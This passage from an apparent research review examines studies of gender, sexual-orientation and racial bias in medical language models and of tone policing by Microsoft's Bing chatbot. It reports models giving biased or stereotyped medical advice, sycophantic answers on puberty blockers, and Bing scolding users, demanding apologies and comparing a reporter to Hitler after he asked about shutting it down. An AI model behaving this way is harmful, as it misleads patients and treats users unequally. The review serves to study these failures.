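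This gap is weaker evidence of bias than a gap between messages that differ only in the patient's gender, because the men and women here had different complaints. If more of the women's cases were borderline, the advice they got would change more easily even if the models ignored gender. The team found similar gaps after removing all gender markers and grouping patients by the gender that each model guessed. Gender bias could explain those gaps, but so could a link between certain complaints and the model's guess.

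A model's response to dramatic or uncertain wording may also affect women indirectly. Earlier research found that people and computers both associate these styles with female writers. If women do write this way more often, a model that treats dramatic messages as less serious would give women worse advice, even when only the style hints at their gender.

The researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical examinations, including simulated conversations with patients. When the model read the whole case at once, swapping the gender lowered accuracy by 7.7 points and adding spaces lowered it by 8.7. Since adding spaces lowered accuracy at least as much as swapping the gender, most of this effect looks like instability rather than a response to gender. Human readers may cope better, as MIT News reports that the same changes did not affect clinicians' accuracy in the team's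 follow-up work.

### Care records and care plans

Social care staff may soon rely on model-written summaries because a client's full record can cover decades. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, compared how such summaries describe men's and women's needs. He used Llama 3 to make gender-swapped copies of 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers for a London local authority. He excluded cases that would not be comparable after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and kept only pairs whose sentences matched in number and length.

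Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Two of them, BART and T5, date from 2019, and the other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, date from 2024. Rickman compared the summaries' emotional tone, how often they mentioned topics such as physical health, and how often they used individual words.

Gemma described men's needs more directly and in more detail than women's. In men's summaries, it used about 5% more words for physical health and 8% more for mental health. It used "disabled" to describe a person 19 times, and 18 of those uses were for men. The table shows its wording for three pairs of records that were identical except for gender.

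| Man's summary | Woman's summary |
|---|---|
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "a complex medical history" | "living alone in a town house" |

Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases across all four models in which a summary contained a term that the original record did not. Gemma had therefore mostly left out women's conditions that were in the records, rather than inventing conditions for men.

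Gemma's summaries of women were more positive than its summaries of men on both measures of tone that Rickman used, partly because they omitted illnesses. Someone who measured only tone could have wrongly concluded that Gemma favoured women. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary sounds too positive could receive less help. Rickman did not test whether care staff would make different decisions after reading the male and female versions of a summary.

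Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men's and women's summaries in tone, topics or individual words. This result is informative because the same tests found bias in Gemma's summaries of the same records. Llama 3 used 13,618 words for physical health for men and 13,696 for women, a difference of about 0.6%. But the result may hold only for this task, since Rickman cites a study in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias when summarising Wikipedia material.

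A few striking examples from the two older models, T5 and BART, are not enough to establish an overall bias. T5 described a man as "reluctant to accept" a skin cream, while the woman's summary called her "verbally and physically abusive". BART added to one woman's summary that she made "unwise decisions". Overall, however, BART used more subjective words, such as "dirty" or "rude", about men, and T5 showed no significant difference on this measure. The older models' summaries differed less consistently than Gemma's, whose bias has the same direction across hundreds of records.

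What a care plan covers can also differ by the patient's gender. For *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025), researchers at Wuhan University had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for one situation, in which a nurse fails to insert a drip into a heart patient's vein and the patient becomes upset and insults the nurse. They requested 100 plans for each of 96 combinations of the patient's sex, age, income, education and home area, so random variation should largely average out.

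Plans for women were about 10% less likely than plans for men to include managing safety and risk (roughly 85% versus 94%). Two experienced heart nurses rated 500 of the plans and scored men's plans 0.34 points higher for safety on a five-point scale. Their ratings for completeness and clinical usefulness did not differ significantly by the patient's sex. GPT-4 included emotional support in nearly every plan, for both women and men.

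The difference in safety goes in one direction, but its cause is unclear. GPT-4 may have given less weight to women's safety, or it may have treated an angry man as more dangerous and added precautions to protect the staff. These would be different stereotypes, and only the first would be a failure to protect women. A second scenario with a calm patient would help distinguish the two explanations. The study used only one scenario and one model, which is now old.

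### Diagnosis and reasoning

Gender has little effect on a model's diagnosis when the symptoms point clearly to one disease. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations from five families with 1,152 vignettes, half of which clearly described anorexia. The models diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case, whoever the patient was. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and none was at the frontier when the researchers collected the answers.

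In the ambiguous cases, identity mattered.

| Diagnosis in ambiguous cases | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Major depression | 37.4% | 49.1% |
| Anything else | 45.1% | 21.1% |

The models chose something other than the two main diagnoses more than twice as often for women as for men. This "anything else" category includes other eating disorders and adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event. Random variation explains little of the gap, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.1, and when they repeated part of the test at 0, the diagnosis stayed the same 97.5% of the time.

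This difference runs opposite to the usual stereotype. Clinicians tend to picture anorexia patients as female and overlook the illness in men, and they diagnose depression more often in women than in men with the same symptoms. McCalla and colleagues suggest that preference training may have overcorrected for such stereotypes, which could also suppress real differences between groups in how common a disease is. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

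The average also combines models with opposite results. The basic versions of Llama and Mistral diagnosed anorexia more often in women, while most of the others did so more often in men. Among Latine patients the gap reversed, with anorexia diagnosed in 13.8% of answers about women and 1% of answers about men. Race had a more consistent effect than gender. All ten configurations diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients, at overall rates of 62% and 24.8%.

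Identity clearly caused these shifts, but it is harder to say who got the worse diagnosis. The researchers consider anorexia the best fit for the ambiguous cases, but in their published example the patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and an assessment of body image finds nothing unusual. Both details make anorexia less likely, so a model that avoided the diagnosis may have been right. The models also had to name a single diagnosis, without the list of alternatives that a clinician would normally want. The 576 ambiguous vignettes combine 192 patient descriptions with three writing styles, so they cover far fewer than 576 medical situations.

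A model can also reach the same diagnosis by different reasoning. For *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues rewrote 2,000 medical questions with "he", "she" or "they" and made further versions that each left out one important symptom, giving about 23,000 questions for each set of pronouns. They used a program to score how similar GPT-4.1's explanations were in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

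The average similarity was about 0.85, and the lowest 5% of pairs scored below roughly 0.73 to 0.75. In the low-scoring pairs that the researchers read, GPT-4.1 sometimes based its reasoning on a different symptom, put the steps in a different order, left out a test or sounded less sure. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the differences to the pronouns, but they report no scores for repeated answers to an unchanged question, so the differences could be ordinary variation in how GPT-4.1 words its answers. All three comparisons between sets of pronouns gave nearly the same average, from 0.844 to 0.856, which is what ordinary variation would produce. Similarity scores also don't measure which answer is better, so they can't show whether women got worse reasoning.

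A developer can tell a chatbot to act as a female or male doctor. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) gave six models 117 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with each model's gender set to female, male or unspecified. In every model, over 90% of the diagnoses were either right under all three assignments or wrong under all three.

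The models were less consistent when the team asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer under all three assignments in over 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81% and the small Llama 3.1 8B in only 59%. Llama more often called the patient's gender relevant or necessary when it was assigned the role of a "male" doctor. Most of the other models' answers varied without a clear direction, and some of that variation may be random. The study varied the doctor's gender, not the patient's, so these results don't show that female patients got worse care.

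### Guessing a patient's gender

Models can often predict a patient's gender from other details, such as a job. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, took 958 social histories from a French hospital and removed the gender, which required care because French job titles and adjectives usually have masculine and feminine forms. Nine open models then rated each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain.

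Occupation was among the strongest influences on the models' guesses about gender. Most models associated manual workers with men, and homemakers and lower-level office and service staff with women. Models also associated smoking and drinking with men. Llama models leaned strongly towards "male", while Qwen models more often declined to guess. Medical versions leaned slightly further than the general models they came from.

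Ngo and colleagues count any departure from "uncertain" as a possible stereotype. But men far outnumber women in some jobs, so a guess based on occupation can be statistically reasonable. When nine people in France did the same task on 100 of the records, five also relied on such clues and four mostly stayed neutral. The guess becomes harmful when a model acts on it as fact. In one example from the study, the model suggested menstrual problems as a diagnosis even though the record stated that the patient was male. That could be right for a trans man, but only if the record indicated that he might menstruate.

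The study did not measure how often such errors occur or whether the guesses change patients' care. But it shows that deleting "Mr" and "she" from a record may not hide the patient's gender, because the record still includes their job and habits.

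## LGBTQ patients: mental health referrals, stereotyped diagnoses and wrong facts

In 2024, researchers gave nine language models the case of a 60-year-old with a fever and a cough, who needs the same care whatever their sexual orientation. Most of the models recommended a mental health assessment if the patient was gay or lesbian, but not if heterosexual. In other audits, models replaced a correct diagnosis with an HIV-related one, or gave trans patients advice that didn't fit their bodies.

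The direction of the errors varies. In a 2026 audit of dizziness cases, models referred Black transgender women to mental health care less often than patients with no identity label. Models make about as many mistakes on questions about LGBTQ health itself as on other questions, but they make different kinds of mistakes.

### Mental health referrals in emergency cases

The fever case comes from an early version of an audit that Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The team asked how urgent each case was, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

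According to UCSF CODEX's summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models more often sent patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation, even without a clinical need. They offered advanced scans more often to patients with high incomes.

The best-known result is that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times too often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but later accounts disagree about what the researchers compared. Chang and colleagues say the models recommended assessments six to seven times more often than was clinically appropriate, with physicians' judgment or the same case without a demographic label as the baseline. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* says six to seven times more often than for "other groups".

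A comparison with physicians also counts the unnecessary referrals that a model makes for everyone. Suppose physicians would refer 5 patients in 100, while a model refers 20 in 100 with no label and 33 in 100 labeled as gay. The model refers gay patients 6.6 times as often as physicians would, but the label accounts for only a 1.65-fold increase, from 20 to 33.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) reported the earlier version, with 500 cases, 23 labels and 432,000 answers. The models recommended a mental health assessment about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients or those with no label. The increase for homeless patients was 41%. These figures may be percentage points, because the team scored answers from 0 to 1, but the preprint is unclear.

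The effect varied between models. Averaged over all 23 labels, the mental health answers differed from those for the unlabelled patient by 25.0% in Qwen-2-72B, 22.2% in GPT-4o and 2.2% in the small Gemma 2 9B. On urgency, tests and treatment, no model's average difference exceeded 2.4%.

The effects on Black patients were small. With all models combined, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to get an urgent rating. The models also recommended hospital admission more often for Black, homeless and transgender patients. Homeless patients were among the groups that got significantly more mental health referrals, but Black patients were not.

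Omar and colleagues then looked at cases in which at least five of the nine models switched to recommending an assessment once the patient had a label. Two physicians found no clinical reason for an assessment in these cases. In four of the five published examples, the label "heterosexual" also triggered the switch. One of these patients was a 45-year-old who had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. In such cases the models may have been reacting to any mention of sexuality, perhaps because doctors seldom write it down unless it matters. That can't be the whole explanation, because LGBTQIA+ patients got more referrals on average than heterosexual patients.

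### Bowel complaints and dizziness

Members of the same team later applied the method to single specialties. For *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 clinic cases with the help of a language model, and two senior gastroenterologists checked them. Ten models answered four questions about 34 versions of each case, for a total of 136,000 answers.

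Compared with an unlabelled patient, the odds ratio for a mental health referral was 1.50 for Black transgender women and 1.44 for Black transgender men. If a model refers 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.50 raises that to about 27%. Only some of the transgender labels had a significant effect. The odds ratio was 1.49 for patients with low incomes, 1.48 for unemployed patients and 1.63 for Black homeless patients. Labelling a patient as a Black transgender woman therefore raised the odds of referral about as much as labelling them as low-income, so the models were not responding to gender identity alone.

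Some of these referrals may have been sensible, since psychological therapy is an accepted treatment for irritable bowel syndrome. But a patient's need for it doesn't depend on the label, so the difference is unjustified. Because Levartovsky and colleagues compared the labelled patients only with the unlabelled one, their results show unequal treatment but not which patients got the better advice.

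The newest of these audits, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It gave twelve models 100 emergency cases, again in 34 versions, and asked five questions about each version ten times, for a total of 2,040,000 answers. The models referred Black transgender women to mental health care 12.2 percentage points less often than unlabelled patients (uncertainty range 10.3 to 14.0). The reduction was 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and 7.7 points for homeless patients whose race was not given.

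Random variation is unlikely to explain the reversal, given so many repeated answers. The reversal also fits poorly with the simple idea that models associate transgender identity with mental illness and always refer accordingly. The models may differ from those in the earlier audits, or referrals may depend on the patient's complaint. Anxiety often causes or accompanies dizziness, so the models may already have referred many unlabelled patients and then referred fewer when a label was added. If so, the patients who lost referrals may have missed useful care. Testing the same models on both the bowel and dizziness cases would help separate these explanations.

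The gaps were largest when the diagnosis was uncertain and shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. The eating-disorder audit by McCalla and colleagues also found that identity made a large difference in ambiguous cases and almost none in clear ones. This is a problem for patients who consult a chatbot, because a first message about feeling dizzy usually contains far less information than a doctor's notes.

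### Does higher risk justify more referrals?

Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment for a labelled patient but not for the unlabelled one. They judged that it openly relied on the patient's background in 30 of them. A common justification in its answers was that LGBTQIA+ and homeless people are more vulnerable to mental illness and that doctors overlook this.

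The claim about risk is correct. *Mental Health Disparities Seen Among Sexual, Gender Minority Populations* (Solomon, 2025) describes an analysis of 413,457 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme. Consultant360, a medical news site, reports that transgender men had 2.11 times the odds of depression, and cisgender women from sexual minorities had 2.09 times the odds of bipolar disorder. These figures account for differences in income, employment, age and race.

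The gap is wider among teenagers. Fierce Healthcare's *The broken pipeline of mental healthcare for LGBTQ teenagers* reports that in national data from 2023, 41% of queer young people had thought about suicide and 20% had attempted it, compared with 13% and 6% of their heterosexual peers. Experts attribute this to the stress of discrimination and bullying, not to the identities themselves. Missing a suicidal patient is much worse than asking an unnecessary question, so a clinician might reasonably be quicker to ask LGBTQ patients about their mood.

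The number of extra referrals the risk would justify is harder to determine, because it depends on how a hospital decides whom to refer. If 10% of comparable patients have depression, an odds ratio of 2.11 means that 19% of the higher-risk group have it. Referring patients in proportion to their risk would mean about twice as many referrals for that group. But if a hospital refers everyone whose risk exceeds 15%, it will refer all the patients in the higher-risk group and none in the other. A large ratio between the groups' referral rates therefore doesn't refute the argument by itself.

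A stronger objection is that clinicians have a better way to find the patients who need help. American guidelines recommend screening all adults for depression, which can start with two short questions. A clinician learns more about a patient from the answers than from a group average, and can also identify depressed patients who are straight. A full assessment takes more time and can draw attention away from the illness that brought the patient in. The two physicians saw no need for one in the cases they reviewed. The published examples of those cases involve patients aged 40 to 70 with complaints such as chest pain and vomiting.

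*Treatment of LGBTQ Patients Hardly a Point of Pride* describes how psychiatrists used to require extensive mental health assessments of transgender people, which acted as gatekeeping. Given this history, a transgender patient who comes in with a cough and gets a psychiatric referral may reasonably feel that the doctor has stopped listening.

The risk argument also doesn't explain what the models do. If the models were responding sensibly to higher risk, they would have referred Black transgender women more often in the dizziness cases too, but they referred them less often.

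### Stereotyped diagnoses in newer models

Chang and colleagues criticise earlier audits for usually putting the identity label at the start of the case, as in "a 45-year-old lesbian patient". Models tend to give early details too much weight, and real notes seldom open with a patient's sexuality unless it is relevant. If the criticism is right, these audits exaggerate the bias patients face in practice.

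Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested this in *Calibrated?* with 2,364 questions about adult patients from the American medical licensing exam. They left out psychiatry questions and any that already mentioned sexual orientation. Nine models, including GPT-5.1, answered each question with and without an added sentence, just before the final question, stating that the patient was homosexual or heterosexual. For four of the models, the researchers also tried putting the label in the opening phrase. The table shows these models' accuracy without a label, in per cent, and how each label changed it, in percentage points.

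| Model | No label | Heterosexual, before the question | Homosexual, before the question | Heterosexual, in the opening | Homosexual, in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44 | −2.65 | −7.21 | −1.97 | −3.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43 | −1.40 | −3.05 | +0.04 | −1.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31 | −1.74 | −2.92 | −0.47 | −1.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.77 | −1.52 | −3.39 | −0.08 | −1.99 |

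Stating the patient's sexual orientation in the opening hurt performance less than stating it just before the question, the reverse of what the criticism predicts. But much of the improvement applied to both gay and straight patients. The gap between them hardly changed in three of the four models and shrank clearly only in OpenBioLLM-70B, from 4.56 to 1.53 points. An irrelevant sentence just before the question seems to lower performance whatever it contains, while the extra loss for gay patients depends much less on where the orientation is stated. Replacing "homosexual", which many people now find dated, with "gay" gave similar results.

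All nine models were less accurate with the homosexual label than with the heterosexual one, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. GPT-5.1 lost 1.35 points with the homosexual label and 0.80 with the heterosexual one, which is no clear difference. When it answered without multiple-choice options, it lost 3.81 and 0.64 points, a significant difference. GPT-5-mini graded these free answers, and an intensive care doctor who checked a sample agreed with 89% of the grades.

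In one case with free-text answers, GPT-5.1 correctly explained a patient's failing kidneys as a complication of his cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. When the patient was labeled homosexual, it instead chose a kidney disease caused by HIV, although nothing in the case suggested HIV, and its confidence remained high. Not every changed answer fits a stereotype. Another model switched from osteoarthritis to gout, which has no obvious connection with being gay. Testoni and Calixto did not count how many of the new errors were stereotyped. Exam questions may also exaggerate the label's effect, because exam writers usually include a detail only if it is a clue.

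A hospital could use a model's confidence to decide which answers a clinician should check. The researchers measured confidence by asking every question ten times and scoring how far the answers agreed, from 0 if they were spread evenly over the four options to 100 if all ten were the same. With the homosexual label, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.05 points, but its average confidence fell by only 0.13 from 91.49, so a check based on confidence would miss many of the additional errors.

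On 423 questions about psychiatry and substance use, where the referral audits suggest the gap would be largest, the homosexual and heterosexual labels had similar effects in the four models tested. GPT-4.1-mini lost 0.95 points with the homosexual label and nothing with the heterosexual one, while Llama-3.2-3B lost more with the heterosexual label. The set is too small to rule out a modest difference, but a large one would probably have shown up. These questions test whether a model answers correctly, whereas the referral audits tested whether it would add a service, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

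Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, tested a newer product, ChatGPT 5.3, in March 2026. They took 50 questions that people had sent to an online counselling site. They gave ChatGPT each question in its original form, with "I identify as straight" added at the start, and with a statement such as "I am a lesbian" added at the start. They asked each version three times.

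The practical advice stayed broadly the same, and ChatGPT never refused to answer. But it mentioned the user's identity in 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and 2 of the 50 straight ones. It stressed identity unnecessarily in 9 LGBTQIA+ versions and none of the straight ones. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT brought up the social pressures on gay men, which his question had not mentioned. It made generalisations about how gay men cope when answering another gay man, whose depression came from chronic pain.

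Callihoo and colleagues counted a version if any of its three answers showed the problem, so the unnecessary emphasis appeared in 9 to 27 of the 150 LGBTQIA+ answers (6% to 18%). A split of nine LGBTQIA+ versions to no straight ones would rarely arise by chance. The researchers also rated two LGBTQIA+ versions and no straight ones as discriminatory, but that difference could easily be chance.

In the version of one question that gave no sexual orientation, a woman asked whether her medication could be causing the voices in her head. ChatGPT replied as if she had asked about being bisexual. The researchers treat this as the model's error, but a mistake in copying the answers or ChatGPT's memory of an earlier chat could also explain it.

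### Who gets the appointment

Stereotypes can also affect who gets access to a service. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, to act as scheduling assistants and give one appointment to either a cisgender or a transgender patient. They presented each of 100 pairs of invented patients in both orders, so that any tendency to choose the patient listed first would cancel out.

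The OpenAI and Gemini models gave the transgender patient significantly more appointments for HIV tests, other STI tests and mental health care. Most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care. Results in Spanish were similar. When asked directly, every model had said both patients should receive equal treatment.

The gynaecology result matters most for trans men. Most gynaecology patients are cisgender women, but that doesn't determine who should go first when two people need an appointment. In one explanation, Llama 3 70B assumed that a transgender patient's gender-affirming care had removed the need for an ultrasound of the womb and ovaries. International standards of care recommend cancer screening for transgender people who still have the relevant organs.

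The test probably overstates how often this would happen in a clinic. The researchers gave the models only each patient's name, age, recorded sex at birth and gender identity, and did not let them declare a tie, so a very slight preference can decide nearly every pair. When both patients had equally urgent symptoms, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Asking the models for an explanation narrowed the gap in gynaecology and prostate care, but it did not help with tests for infections, and it increased the preference for transgender patients in mental health care.

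Hirsch and colleagues also measured the associations behind such choices. They gave the models positive and negative words and asked them to match each one with "cisgender" or "transgender". The score was

bias = share of "transgender" words that are negative + share of "cisgender" words that are positive − 1

If a model receives five positive and five negative words, and matches four negative words and one positive word with "transgender", both shares are 0.8 and the score is 0.6. An even split gives 0. Most scores were above zero in both languages, particularly for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. A link between "transgender" and dishonesty could do harm in medicine, where treatment often depends on whether a clinician believes the patient. But matching words is very different from writing medical advice, and this test alone can't show that patients would get worse care.

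### Questions about LGBTQ health

Identity should have made no difference to the answer in any of these tests. Chang and colleagues wrote 38 prompts with specialists, and these also include questions in which identity matters. Of the 38, 21 mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity or subject. They sent each prompt once to the May 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and a GPT-4 system that Stanford's clinicians use.

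Depending on the model, 43–62% of answers were inappropriate when the prompt contained an identity term and 47–65% when it did not. Inaccuracy was the most common reason in both groups. The similar rates are weak evidence of equal quality, because each model gave only 21 answers to prompts with an identity term and 17 to prompts without one, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 45 percentage points or more. The two sets of prompts also differ in content, since four LGBTQIA+ questions had no version without an identity term.

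The kinds of errors differed more than the number of errors. The models mostly got guidelines wrong when there was no identity term, but when there was one, they also gave answers that made no sense for the patient's body or relied on stereotypes.

In one question, a trans man considering hormone therapy asked whether testosterone would make him infertile. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered that testosterone suppresses sperm production and suggested freezing sperm beforehand. The model had apparently given him an answer for cisgender men, in whom testosterone treatment does suppress sperm production. A trans man doesn't produce sperm, and he needed to know how testosterone affects the ovaries and that he could freeze eggs before treatment. Someone who trusted the answer might lose that chance.

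Another prompt was a clinical note about a 34-year-old man with a runny nose and a cough. The note recorded several male partners far down, under sexual activity. Claude 3 Haiku reasonably listed COVID-19 as a possible cause but justified it partly by his male partners. It also suggested checking his airways for chlamydia or gonorrhoea, though he had no sore throat and these infections would not explain a cold. It did not suggest this for the man whose note left out sexuality. The difference could come from the number of partners as well as their sex. Testing a note about a man with several female partners would help to separate the two.

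The third example concerns puberty blockers, drugs that pause puberty. The researchers asked why prescribing them to a trans child is dangerous, why it is not dangerous, and what the benefits and risks are. When the question was why the drugs are dangerous, the Stanford system's answer left out the possible psychological benefits and the views of medical societies. When the question was why they are not dangerous, the answer included the claim that bone density typically recovers after treatment, which research has not established. The neutral question got a balanced answer. The two slanted answers are examples of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the view a question implies. Sycophancy can mislead a worried parent in either direction, but it is not a difference in treatment between two patients.

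Models also misused details that had nothing to do with identity. GPT-4o recommended an electrocardiogram for a healthy 19-year-old student partly because he was interested in a cardiology career. Some apparent prejudice may therefore be a general failure to ignore irrelevant details. For a gay patient, though, the irrelevant detail often leads models to suggest a stigmatised illness rather than just an unnecessary heart test.

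These results also depend on the reviewers' judgment, which limits them. Three medical trainees rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, but they could see the identity terms and had helped write the prompts with particular biases in mind. They could also mark an answer as biased because it differed from the answer to the matching prompt without an identity term. For example, they objected when a model told a gay man to "be honest" about his symptoms but didn't tell the man in the matching prompt to do so. This rule can reveal subtle bias, but it also makes reviewers more likely to find bias in the LGBTQIA+ answers. Because each prompt ran only once, some differences between paired answers may also be random.

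### Guidance that is new or disputed

Some answers counted as wrong because medical organisations disagree or had recently changed their advice. Claude 3 Haiku correctly said that lesbian women need the same cervical screening as other women, but the reviewers marked the answer as inaccurate because it said that the American Cancer Society recommends starting at 21. The society recommends 25, while the US Preventive Services Task Force, which the answer also named, recommended 21. This error has nothing to do with bias against lesbian women.

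No model recommended preventive doxycycline for a patient who had condomless sex with men and women. Chang and colleagues treat this as poor knowledge of LGBTQIA+ health. But the American guideline they cite came out in June 2024, a month after the versions of the models they tested, so the final guideline could not have been in the training data. Trial results had appeared in 2023, so a model with very thorough training data could still have mentioned the drug.

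Puberty blockers are the most disputed case. The Endocrine Society supports their use for some transgender adolescents, and *Treatment of LGBTQ Patients Hardly a Point of Pride* cites research linking them to much lower odds of suicidal thoughts. In 2024 the Cass Review, an independent review for England's National Health Service, judged the evidence weak, and the service stopped prescribing the drugs routinely. American and English reviewers might therefore grade the same answer differently. The Stanford reviewers criticised overstatement in both directions, which makes their grading of these answers more credible. An audit can avoid much of the dispute by checking whether a model reports the same evidence whichever way the question leans.

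## Tone policing by deployed chatbots

Most audits of medical answers compare the advice that different patients get, so they would miss tone policing, such as a chatbot withholding help until a user who complains of racism calms down. *AI and racism* (Appignani and Sanchez, *Discourse Studies*, 2024), a study of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, provides the main published evidence that a chatbot has done this. Its findings describe a chatbot that Microsoft has since replaced, and its method can't show whether Bing treated complaints of racism worse than other arguments.

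### Recognising it in a transcript

In a 1981 speech about anger, before the term "tone policing" existed, the American poet Audre Lorde described a white woman who asked her to say how she felt, but not too harshly. The term later spread through feminist and anti-racist writing online. *Nice Try, Kiddo* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) classes tone policing as a kind of ad hominem, an attack on the person instead of the argument. Treating the anger as a fault makes the speaker seem less competent and the point less worth answering. The speaker usually belongs to a marginalised group, and prejudice may already have lowered their credibility.

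Suppose a user writes to a health chatbot, "I waited five hours with a broken wrist while the white guy next to me got morphine. This is racist bullshit. What can I do?" The table gives four invented replies.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Tone policing | "I understand you're upset, but that language isn't constructive. I'm happy to help once we can discuss this respectfully." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with complaints about hospitals." |
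| Request to stop abuse, if the user has also called the chatbot a moron | "Please don't insult me. You can complain to the hospital's patient advocate, and I can help you write the letter." |
| Neutral disagreement | "Five hours is a long wait with a fracture. It may not have been racism, because he may have had a more dangerous injury. Your records should show when staff assessed your pain." |

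One way to check a reply for tone policing is to cross out everything about the user's tone and see what remains. The tone-policing reply has nothing useful left. The reply that asks the user to stop the abuse still contains an answer to the question, and the request is about an insult aimed at the chatbot rather than anger at the hospital. The refusal doesn't mention tone, and a calm user would presumably get it too.

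A chatbot can comment on a user's feelings or wording without tone policing. "That sounds infuriating" acknowledges anger without objecting to it, and a user who wants help with a complaint letter has asked for advice on wording. The model that told only a gay patient to "be honest" about his symptoms may have been condescending, but it was not tone policing, because he had not complained of discrimination.

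### The Bing study

Microsoft launched the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, in February 2023. Appignani and Sanchez analysed their own conversations with it and concluded that it policed users' tone in various ways and engaged in racial gaslighting, which means leading people to doubt their own perception of racism. In their view, this disciplined users "away from critical anti-racist ideological engagement" and towards white supremacy.

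Their method, critical discourse analysis, is a form of close reading used to study how language maintains power. An analyst typically works through a conversation and asks what each reply does, what it takes for granted, and who can change the subject or end the exchange. The analyst then relates these patterns to inequalities in society. The method interprets particular conversations and does not estimate how common the patterns are.

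The claim covers how the product works as well as how the chatbot words its answers. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that programs called classifiers checked users' messages and the generated answers for harmful content. If a classifier flagged something, Bing could withhold the answer, redirect the user to another topic or send them to ordinary search.

Microsoft also capped conversations at five exchanges, according to its *The new Bing & Edge*. After that, the user had to start a new topic and the chatbot lost the context. Microsoft said long conversations could confuse the model.

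Bing could also end a conversation early. The Business Standard's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* quotes one closing message, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation", which also thanked the user for their patience. Someone who had just described racism could take this as a rebuke. They would not know whether their subject, their tone or a single word had triggered it, and they would have to start again, perhaps in milder terms, to continue. Ending chats this way could pressure users to soften what they say, even if the chatbot never commented on their tone. Showing that users were affected this way would require evidence of how they behaved afterwards, which the researchers' own conversations can't provide.

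### Was race the reason?

Bing also ended conversations that had nothing to do with race. The reporter for The Business Standard thanked it for being so cheerful, then clicked on a question Bing had suggested, about how it felt about being a search engine, and got the closing message. When she asked whether she had said something wrong, Bing sent several blank replies. Later she asked if she could call it Sydney, its internal name at Microsoft, and it ended the chat with "This conversation is over. Goodbye."

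Bing also scolded users in ordinary arguments. *Bing Unbound* describes one about the current year and a film's showtimes, in which Bing threatened to end the chat unless the user apologised. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes what appears to be the same argument, in which Bing called the user "wrong, confused, and rude" and told them to apologise, stop arguing or start a new conversation. WFAE (2023), an American radio station, carried an interview with a reporter whom Bing compared to Hitler after he asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down.

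Bing therefore rebuked users and closed conversations over subjects other than race. But these cases don't show that it treated all subjects alike, because nobody counted how often each subject led to these responses. People also publicised these exchanges because they were strange, and Microsoft kept changing the product. Even if a chatbot cut off every heated subject equally often, it could place a greater burden on people who experience racism, because they have more reason to bring it up.

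The researchers' own messages may have shaped the replies. Microsoft said that in long sessions the model sometimes tried to "reflect in the tone in which it is being asked", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was considering ending conversations before this happened. Researchers interested in tone policing might write sharper messages than most users, or persist for longer. A provoked reply can still be tone policing if it objects to anger about racism and ignores the racism, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users got such replies.

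Close reading has advantages over counting. "Let's talk about something else" is harmless after a joke but dismissive after a complaint of racism, and a program that looks for rude words would miss the difference. Sheng and colleagues note that no word or phrase always indicates a personal attack. Many audits send one question and score one answer, so they cannot record a chatbot withdrawing from a conversation. A clear transcript can establish that tone policing happened and help researchers decide what to count, but they need a comparison to find out whether race was the cause.

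### A controlled version of the study

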